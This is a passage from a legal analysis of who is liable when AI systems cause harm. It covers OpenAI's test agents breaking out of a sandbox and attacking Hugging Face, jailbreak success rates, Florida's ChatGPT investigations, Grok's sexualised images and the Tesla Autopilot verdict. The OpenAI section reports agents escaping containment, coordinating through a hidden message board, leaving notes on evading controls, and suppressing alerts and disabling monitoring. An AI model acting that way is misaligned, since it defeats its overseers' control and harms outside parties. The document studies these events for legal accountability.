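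| 5–6 July | Incident leaders and responders | An intruder's administrator-level control of the same server | Took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the known routes |
| 7 July | OpenAI | | Resumed hacking tests |
| 19–20 July | Security staff | Unusual activity, then a link to the Hugging Face break-in | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible on 5 July didn't know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Security responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but that information hadn't reached the people in charge.

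In the podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), law professor Peter Salib says of the May sighting that someone at OpenAI removed the message board but didn't raise an alarm. One theory is that this person saw a single agent leaving notes and didn't realise that others were answering. Salib infers that an agent getting around its limits would seem unremarkable only to people who saw agents try such things all the time.

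Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this timeline. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and concentrated on the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI also has an interest in describing its knowledge as scattered, since that supports a finding of negligence rather than recklessness. Its emails and incident logs will be better evidence of what it knew, if a court gets to see them.

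### Recklessness or negligence?

Cohen and colleagues made a case that OpenAI was reckless before the company published its timeline. OpenAI had told highly capable models to exploit software flaws, deliberately turned off safeguards and left a restricted link between the test environment and the outside. Turning off safeguards is weak evidence of recklessness by itself, because a test with them on wouldn't show what the models could do. But with the safeguards off, the test environment had to contain the models.

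The timeline strengthens the case, because OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that the server had been under hostile control. By then its staff had seen agents reach the internet, communicate with each other and use the server to move through the network. OpenAI also could have taken precautions. It already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. An even simpler precaution would have been to wait another week to find out what had happened to the server.

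A clearer instruction to the models might have helped too. In the UK tests of Astra, instructions that ruled out internet access more explicitly stopped nearly all the outside attacks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents in July, so outsiders can't tell whether it took this precaution.

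OpenAI's best argument that it was merely negligent is that the July responders took the problem seriously. They took the server down, withdrew the credentials agents had used, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The agents then escaped through a different flaw that nobody knew about. If the leaders believed the repairs had solved the problem, they misjudged the risk but didn't consciously disregard it. Staff who constantly saw agents misbehave without hurting anyone may also have stopped noticing the danger, much as the Turin chief executive came to rely on his workers putting out small fires.

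Some damaging facts are weak evidence of fault because they were discovered later. OpenAI's investigators found that agents in an unrelated exercise had already used other people's exposed credentials in May to create material on Hugging Face. OpenAI's account does not show that any employee knew this when testing resumed.

There is good published evidence of negligence. In its summary, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, uses "could have" instead, which means only that an earlier response was possible.

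Whether OpenAI was reckless depends mostly on what its on-call staff knew on 27 June. They knew that agents were using the server to move through the network, and they advised against stopping the test. If one of them realised that the agents might get out and attack somebody else, that person knowingly helped to take the risk, and *respondeat superior* could attribute that recklessness to OpenAI. An English court would probably not treat on-call staff as senior managers, and the leaders who might qualify apparently didn't know enough. The timeline in OpenAI's shorter summary omits the 27 June alert, skipping from 26 June to 4 July.

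### Could a formula settle what a company knows?

Perrier's 2025 proposal would avoid the search for a guilty employee by scoring how quickly and reliably a company could establish a fact. Under the proposal, a company has actual knowledge if it ran a reliable enough procedure and got the answer, and constructive knowledge if it could have run one but didn't. The 27 June alert would count as actual knowledge, at least about the message board, because responders investigated and drew the right conclusion. On 7 July, OpenAI could have found a link between the May sighting and the July compromise by searching its records.

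Suppose such a search had three steps: finding the records, having an AI model summarise them, and having a person check the summary. If each step works 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole search works about 73% of the time (0.9³). If the search takes six hours, its score depends on the reference time.

| Reference time | Discount for delay | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 / (1 + 6/24) = 0.80 | 0.58 |
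| One week | 1 / (1 + 6/168) = 0.97 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.7, OpenAI would count as knowing of the link if the court chose a week, but not if it chose a day. The law specifies neither the threshold nor the time period. Perrier tests the idea in a simulation with 62 invented documents, four questions and two imaginary firms, one with old search tools and one with modern ones. The simulation shows how to calculate the scores, but it can't show where a court should set the threshold.

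A company with better search tools would also count as knowing more, which gives a firm some reason to keep its records disorganized. Perrier responds with a second measure, the share of legally important facts that a firm is able to find out, and sensibly treats a low share as evidence of negligence. The score solves the problem of scattered facts about as well as the Bank of New England instruction does, but neither can show that anybody connected the facts from May with those from July and went ahead regardless.

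### The computer-misuse statutes

Even proof of recklessness might not be enough for a hacking charge. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, punishes a person who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional. Congress chose the word "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins says the crime is to "knowingly hack a website". OpenAI's staff meant the models to stay inside the test, and no published evidence suggests that any of them wanted the models in Hugging Face's systems.

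Cohen and colleagues draw support from *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program in 1988 that copied itself between computers. He wanted it to spread without slowing anything down, so he designed it to check first whether a machine already had a copy. He made it copy itself anyway one time in seven, in case administrators faked the answer. He badly underestimated how often the program would reach the same machine, and computers at universities and military sites crashed. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute then in force required intent only for the access, not for the damage.

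Morris built his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged the damage it would do, whereas OpenAI misjudged whether its models would enter other people's computers at all. The same difference weakens another case that Cohen and colleagues cite, *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a remote update damaged a car's system, because Porsche meant the update to reach the car.

A prosecutor could overcome this problem by finding an employee who saw the agents inside Hugging Face and let them continue. By OpenAI's account, there was no such employee, because the discovery came on 20 July, a week after the main attack. A June 2026 executive order made hacking that uses AI a priority for federal prosecutors, but an order can't remove an element of the offence. Hugging Face would face the same obstacle if it sued under the statute, because section 1030(g) requires a violation. That section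 also rules out claims for negligent software design.

British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. The law firm asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that can do real damage online. Other sections of the Act cover recklessness about damage, but only if the person knows their act on the computer is unauthorised.

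Dutch law might close part of the gap without a new offence. Computer intrusion there requires intent, and conditional intent is generally enough. A prosecutor could argue that after May and June there was a considerable chance that the agents would break into somebody's systems again, a much larger chance than the 1 in 500 that the court found too small in the HIV case. The prosecutor would still have to show that OpenAI accepted that outcome, and the repairs of 5 and 6 July are good evidence that it didn't.

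### Where the state investigations stand

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told OpenAI in a letter on 3 August that it had been "on notice" of the risks. They relied on press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop running this kind of test until it could show it could do so safely. Alabama followed with its subpoena about staff concerns.

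California opened its own investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Duball also mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission probe into OpenAI and other developers. On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice had served a subpoena too.

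The legal action furthest along is California's lawsuit, filed in San Francisco on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and that its officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

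The suit is civil, and California chose claims that largely avoid the question of whose knowledge counts. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance. California's unfair competition law doesn't generally require proof of intent, so the state needn't show that any one employee saw the whole danger. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000, though a court might count violations differently. The orders California wants matter more than the penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

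### What the next developer can't claim

Mishcon de Reya expects the next company in OpenAI's position to find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the consequences. For negligence, this is plainly right. A reasonable developer of comparable models now knows that agents in separate tests can find one another, that they can break out through an undiscovered flaw, and that they may attack outsiders to cheat. OpenAI could fairly say in July that it didn't know about the flaw its agents used, but that is a poor excuse for a developer who now relies only on containment with no known flaws.

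Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer that relies on monitors alone can no longer treat them as certain to work.

Recklessness still requires that someone at the company was actually aware of the risk, and worldwide publicity can support that finding but doesn't prove it. Publicity is strong evidence against a head of security at a leading lab, but much weaker against the founder of a small firm whose models can't yet do anything similar. However, OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon.

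The next developer may also find it harder to say that one person saw the danger and another made the decision. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under a rule like that, the person who sees the warning has to decide whether the test continues. If that person lets it run without establishing that the alarm is false, and the agents break into a hospital's computer systems, a prosecutor will know whose state of mind to examine.

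## Does it matter that the user misused or jailbroke the model?

No outsider told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but models often do harm only because a user wants them to. Suppose a man asks the medication chatbot how much of a common drug would kill his aunt. It refuses, but he keeps trying to get past its safeguards until it answers, and then he poisons her. The firm's tests had shown that about 1 in 100 such attempts succeed. Its lawyers will say that he chose to kill, and that the firm had tried to stop people like him.

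### When another person's crime breaks the chain

The first half of that defence is often enough in criminal law. Common-law courts generally treat an adult's free, deliberate and informed act as the cause of what follows, and don't look for earlier causes. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a dealer prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the dealer's manslaughter conviction because the man had freely chosen to inject. The dealer obviously expected him to inject, so the ruling shows that foreseeing another person's choice doesn't by itself make someone the cause of it.

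A specific warning can change the result. In 2021 a teenager killed four pupils at a Michigan high school. His parents had bought him the pistol days earlier, and that morning the school showed them his drawing of a gun and a bleeding body. The parents left him in class and didn't mention the pistol. A state appeals court let the case go to trial because the shooting was a reasonably foreseeable result of the parents' conduct. In 2024, separate juries convicted each parent of involuntary manslaughter.

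Tort law goes further. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. The older Restatement (Second) of Torts has a similar rule. A third person's act, even a crime, doesn't excuse the defendant if the risk of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct negligent. The chatbot refuses to give out fatal doses because somebody might use them, so the firm had to plan for poisoners.

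That doesn't yet make the firm liable. The decorator would probably have owed nothing if he had locked the door and the thief had picked the lock. Like a picked lock, a jailbreak shows that there was a safeguard, and the parties then have to argue about whether a reasonable firm would have had a better one. A user who asks a plain question and gets a dangerous answer hasn't had to get past any safeguard.

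### What a jailbreak rate makes foreseeable

English judges have sometimes required more than foreseeability before holding one person liable for another's crime. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), boys from a youth detention centre escaped at night while the officers supervising them slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care. Lord Reid thought that another person's act should break the chain of causation unless it was very likely to happen.

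A person who badly wants an answer will try again after a failed attempt, so even a 1% chance of success per attempt adds up, as the small chance of injury did across many conversations. The table gives the chance of at least one success, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Jailbreak rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
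| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A firm whose model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts can't call a successful one unforeseeable, especially if it lets people keep trying. Suspending an account after five refused attempts would cut a user's chance of success from 63% over 100 attempts to about 5%, as long as the user can't open another account. A better filter alone would have to cut the success rate per attempt from 1% to about 0.05% to get the same result over 100 attempts.

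Real attempts aren't independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate a user's chance of success. If the filter's 1% failure rate comes from one topic in a hundred that it misses completely, someone asking about any other topic will never succeed. But users also learn from refusals and share what works, so the next person may succeed on the first try. OpenAI reports that prompt injection against Astra succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time. If attempts were independent, that would mean a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt and a 45% chance of success within 100.

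Foreseeing a jailbreak is also different from foreseeing a death. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for a fatal dose, making 100 attempts each, and about 630 get an answer. If 1 in 1,000 of those 630 then kills somebody who would otherwise have lived, the firm should expect about 0.6 deaths. This excludes killings that would have happened anyway because the poisoner could have found the dose in a library. The firm's knowledge is only statistical, but a jury could still find the firm reckless if it could easily suspend accounts and didn't.

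For an open-weight model, the jailbreak rate measured at release is of little use. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download and run the model. Users can make unlimited jailbreak attempts in private, or retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer has no accounts to suspend and can't recall the copies.

Publishing a model's weights changes when the developer is at fault. A firm that hosts its own chatbot can fix it on the day it learns that people are getting it to tell them fatal doses, and the firm becomes more culpable with each day it waits. An open-weight developer can fix only the next version, so its fault depends almost entirely on what it knew when it released this one. It should therefore test the model with the safeguards removed before release. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers study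 the model and lets a hospital run it without sending patient records to anyone. These benefits help to justify the risk, but the developer can't also rely on a promise to fix the released model as problems appear.

### What an accomplice has to intend

A prosecutor could instead charge a company as an accomplice to the user's crime. This avoids most of the causation problem, because an accomplice is guilty even though someone else chose to commit the crime. The difficulty is the level of fault required. Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, wrote in *United States v. Peoni* (1938) that an accomplice must take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", though other legal systems require less.

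| Rule | Fault required of the helper |
|---|---|
| US federal law and the *Model Penal Code* | Purpose: wanting the crime to succeed |
| English accessory law | Intention to assist or encourage the crime |
| New York's lesser offence of criminal facilitation | Believing that one is probably helping someone who intends a crime |
| French complicity | Helping knowingly |
| German aiding | Intent, including dolus eventualis, with limits for everyday business |

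The German limits matter most for AI companies. If a supplier knows that a customer intends to commit a crime, providing ordinary goods or services can count as aiding it. If the supplier only thinks that a crime is possible, German courts usually don't treat the sale as aiding, unless the risk was so high that the supplier was in effect supporting someone plainly inclined to commit the crime. An AI company that knows only its jailbreak rate has no particular customer in mind, so providing the model would normally not count as aiding.

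American courts have similarly held that a company doesn't aid and abet misuse of its service merely by knowing that it happens. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of one of 39 people killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting, because the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms and hadn't done enough to remove it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that offering the group the same services as everyone else, and failing to stop the group from using them, was not the "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" that the law requires.

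In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government argued that American gun makers aided illegal sales by supplying dealers who armed the cartels. The Supreme Court, again unanimous, rejected the claim because Mexico hadn't identified particular criminal sales that the makers assisted, and the makers mostly sold to distributors rather than directly to dealers. A company doesn't aid its customers' crimes merely by selling a product it knows some of them will misuse, even if it could do more to prevent those crimes. On that reasoning, publishing a jailbreak rate of 8.5% doesn't make a developer an accomplice to whoever jailbreaks its model.

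Neither ruling protects an AI company from a negligence claim. Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because a federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over other people's crimes. AI companies have no equivalent statute written for them. The *Taamneh* court also said that suppliers could be liable for aiding and abetting if they provide a routine service in an unusual way or sell something exceptionally dangerous. It cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets, far more than his patients could have needed.

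Just Security compares two later prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a site known for prostitution ads, rewrote ads and coached customers on getting past its own moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty and juries convicted three more. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. The guide infers that detailed, tailored help is a sign of criminal purpose.

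That sign is much less reliable for a chatbot. Its help can be as specific as anything Backpage's staff provided, yet the company may not know the conversation took place. In *R v Chail* (2023), an English court sentenced a man who had entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a Replika chatbot about his plan, and it replied, "That's very wise." Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a person who gave such encouragement would probably be guilty as an accessory, since even a few approving words can be enough. But the software had no guilty mind, and the judge didn't consider whether the company behind it was liable.

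### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida is trying to close that gap. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University, and prosecutors charged a student with murder. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), court filings include more than 200 AI messages as evidence, and the trial was then due to begin on 19 October 2026.

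Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), relies on a Florida rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026), ChatGPT is accused of giving specific advice on weapons, timing and location.

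Uthmeier's comparison leaves out intent, the hardest element to prove. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, a human adviser who gave the same answers would be guilty only if he consciously intended the crime to be committed and did or said something intended to bring it about. ChatGPT can't supply that intent, so prosecutors have to show that someone at OpenAI had it. They subpoenaed two years of policies and training materials on threats and on reporting crimes to the police, along with organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT staff. These records may show what OpenAI knew about violent users in general. But OpenAI would be an accomplice only if somebody there knew of this user's plan and wanted it to succeed, and no published evidence points to that.

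OpenAI denies responsibility. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and didn't encourage illegal activity, and that the company had volunteered information to the police. If ChatGPT didn't encourage illegal activity, that is a strong answer to the charge of aiding. The public availability of the facts is a weaker defense, because a few quick answers fitted to one person's plan can be more useful than the same facts scattered across the internet.

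In June, OpenAI made another argument about two Florida shooting cases, saying that its models had repeatedly urged the users to seek real-world support (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). This also makes it harder to prove that the models encouraged the users. But it implies that the conversations contained signs of distress, and investigators will want to know whether anyone who could act on those signs ever saw them.

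The warning was clearer in a Canadian case, in which an attacker killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI has said that it banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content and considered telling the police, but decided that the danger didn't seem imminent enough. That is close to the specific notice the Michigan parents had. It makes a claim of negligence or recklessness much stronger, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI wanted the crime to succeed, and banning the account suggests the opposite.

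Florida prosecutors could also use a lower fault level. State law makes it manslaughter to cause a death by culpable negligence, which Florida courts treat as reckless disregard for human life. The gunman's own choice would again be a problem for that charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented the deaths, and that the danger was specific enough that his decision did not break the chain of causation.

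Uthmeier's civil suit, filed on 1 June, mostly avoids the need to prove purpose. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) says that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters, but it also accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers and creating a public nuisance, and accuses its chief executive, Sam Altman, of reckless and wilful conduct. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the suit also alleges negligence and gross negligence. Under Florida's consumer law, a company faces penalties for a "wilful" violation if it knew *or should have known* that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so "wilful" here includes what most lawyers would call negligence.

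On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order would bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety or developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Much of the motion's evidence concerns OpenAI's agents, including the Hugging Face attack, so the excuse of user misuse has little bearing on it. An injunction also aims to prevent future harm, so the company's past state of mind matters less. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry rather than for one company.

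The criminal investigation was still under way on 8 September, when Uthmeier also called for new legislation, according to Rohrer's *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (2026). *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the civil suit is back in state court after a federal judge ruled that the federal court had no jurisdiction. Other states have followed with civil claims. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (International Business Times, 2026) lists Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and also reports action by Iowa. Their suits, filed on 14 October, include allegations that ChatGPT encouraged suicidal behaviour, which families have also alleged in their own suits.

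### Grok's sexualised images

The misuse defence is weakest when the product does what users openly ask of it. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women so that they appeared in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's image feature produced over 11 days and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. That estimate includes images of people in swimwear and doesn't separate out those made without consent. Even so, about 65% of the sample was sexualised, a higher rate than developers usually find for jailbreaks, even when they select the attacks themselves.

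The company could hardly have missed it, because Grok posted many of the images publicly on X, which Grok's developer, xAI, owned. On 3 January, Elon Musk, who controlled both, wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. His statement put the responsibility on users, but it also shows he knew of the issue while the feature was still running. On 9 January, X limited image requests in its public threads to paying subscribers. Five days later, it announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing.

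Musk said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. He suggested that people might sometimes get unexpected results by attacking its safeguards, and said the company fixed such bugs immediately. If such attacks were the only cause, xAI would have taken precautions that users defeated. Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another, telling it that the people shown hadn't consented. In mid-January it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. At the end of the month, after new restrictions were introduced, it did so for 29 of 43. The reporters had asked openly, so attacks on the safeguards don't explain these results.

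The evidence supports recklessness about harm to adults better than it supports intent. By early January xAI knew the harm was continuing and could easily have switched the feature off, but it left the feature partly available. Its restrictions are some evidence that it hadn't accepted the harm, but they came late and failed to block most of the reporters' second-round requests. The case involving images of children is harder to judge, because Musk denied knowing of any that showed nudity and outsiders can't see what xAI's staff had reported to him.

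French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Musk to a voluntary interview in April. Their investigation covers, among other things, suspected complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children. French law requires an accomplice to have helped knowingly, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone at X wanted users to make such images. Knowing that the service was producing them and continuing to supply it could be enough, although a court would still have to decide whose knowledge counted and how specific it was.

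Most other proceedings don't depend on complicity. Britain's communications regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general all opened investigations in January. In March an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from generating sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. Grok's continued ability to produce such images was enough to justify the order. If xAI keeps such a feature running after a court has ordered it to stop, the company will have a much harder time saying that it trusted its safeguards.

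### Putting companies on notice

On 3 December 2026, the American group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other AI companies, trying to warn them before another shooting. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 prosecutors signed the letter, including all five New York City district attorneys. They asked for safeguards such as blocking help with illegal guns and having people review high-risk conversations. They also asked for a crisis protocol for users who combine an interest in firearms with violent or suicidal intent, which the user couldn't undo by rewording the request.

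A year earlier, 42 state attorneys general had warned OpenAI and other developers that they might be liable if their products encouraged crimes. The December letter is more useful as evidence because it names particular precautions. A company that received it can't easily say later that nobody had suggested them. But the letter doesn't identify a dangerous user, so it gives a company only the general awareness that was not enough in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*. It could help prove negligence or recklessness but would do little to show that the company was an accomplice.

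Ignoring one of the requests doesn't automatically make a company reckless either. The prosecutors want companies to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams, and complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police. Suppose 1 in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were planning a shooting, and a detector caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 720 real planners and 800,000 innocent people. Reporting all of them would overwhelm the police and expose many private conversations, so OpenAI would have a good reason to have staff read the flagged conversations first, but not to leave them unread.

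The letter also went to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. DeepSeek could add a crisis protocol to its own app, but not to the copies that people have already downloaded. The letter arrived after DeepSeek had released those models, so it isn't evidence of what DeepSeek knew at the time, though a prosecutor could use it as evidence of what DeepSeek knew at its next release.

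## What have courts done with makers who knew their systems failed?

In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The evidence included a 2017 recommendation from federal crash investigators that carmakers restrict where drivers could use such systems, which Tesla had not done. Tesla has appealed.

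### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road. Off highways it limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee had pressed the accelerator to reach 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

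McGee admitted that he had looked down and run the stop sign. But the car had detected the sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, and it did not brake or sound an alarm. Tesla argued that the automatic brakes were designed to avoid a moving vehicle ahead in the same lane, not the side of a parked one.

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) is the most detailed public account of what Tesla knew. Judge Beth Bloom issued it five weeks before the verdict. At that stage she had to view the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so she decided only what a jury could find.

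The 2017 recommendations came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, it urged six carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to get better at detecting inattentive drivers. Tesla, one of the six, didn't respond. Tesla's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could still use it on Card Sound Road. According to the plaintiffs' experts, General Motors already had a system that drivers couldn't switch on outside approved roads. Tesla had commissioned a survey in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

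Tesla's data also showed that Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention. He often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive, then continued his trip. When he crashed, he had already been locked out once on that trip and was one warning away from another lockout. McGee was more like one of the medication chatbot's 40 flagged users than like its average user. One of the plaintiffs' experts said that a week's suspension after three lockouts would have prevented the crash. However, the order doesn't show that anyone at Tesla had looked at McGee's record before he crashed.

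### Two courts and similar evidence

Four months before Judge Bloom's order, a Florida appeal court refused to let another family seek punitive damages from Tesla. Jeremy Banner died when his Model 3 drove under a lorry's trailer about ten seconds after he switched on Autopilot. Kuntz (2025) wrote for a unanimous panel in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* that a carmaker owes punitive damages in Florida only if its disregard for human life was equivalent to manslaughter. Florida's jury instruction on manslaughter requires that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that its conduct was likely to cause death or great bodily injury.

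The panel found no evidence of that. It called Autopilot "state-of-the-art", said the system met all industry and regulatory standards, and noted that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology that it had not advertised and that did not exist.

Judge Bloom declined to follow that decision. She said her case had a fuller record, with evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other carmakers had avoided it, and that Tesla could have done the same. A reasonable jury could therefore find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and maximise profit.

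The two cases are more alike than Judge Bloom's reasoning suggests. Banner's family had also relied on government warnings and eight similar crashes, and Tesla calls the evidence in the two cases materially identical. The decisions differ mainly on whether a fix was available. The appeal court thought the family was demanding technology nobody had, while Judge Bloom had expert evidence that a competitor was already selling it.

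Neither court estimated how likely a death was. Autopilot was plainly unlikely to kill anyone on a given trip. If "likely" means that at least one Tesla driver would probably die, almost any carmaker would meet that condition, for the same reason that a large chatbot firm can be nearly certain of injuring someone. Judge Bloom largely avoided this problem by asking what Tesla did once it had a warning and could respond to it.

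### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jurors accepted the two main criticisms of Autopilot's design, that it could be used on unsuitable roads and that it did too little to keep drivers attentive.

Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) explains that the jury could award punitive damages if it found, by clear and convincing evidence, either *intentional misconduct* or *gross negligence*. Intentional misconduct meant that Tesla actually knew its conduct was wrongful and highly likely to cause injury, and went ahead anyway. Gross negligence meant conduct so reckless or careless that it amounted to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, people's safety. Because either finding was enough, the award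 doesn't show that the jury thought Tesla intended any harm. Florida's version of gross negligence is close to what other American states call recklessness.

The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share is a third, about $43 million, and punitive damages bring its total to $243 million. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The cap rises to four times if the defendant acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and its managers actually knew of the danger and the high likelihood of injury. No cap applies if the defendant specifically intended to harm the victim and did so.

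| Limit on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The jury's award | $200 million | $243 million |
| Three times Tesla's share of compensation | $128 million | $170 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share of compensation | $43 million | $85 million |

Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to one of the lower figures. It said that McGee alone had caused the crash, and that no car in 2019 could have stopped for him while his foot was on the accelerator. This is a serious argument about the brakes, but it is weaker against the claim that Autopilot shouldn't have been available to him on that road, although he might have dropped his phone in any car. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused a $60 million settlement offer.

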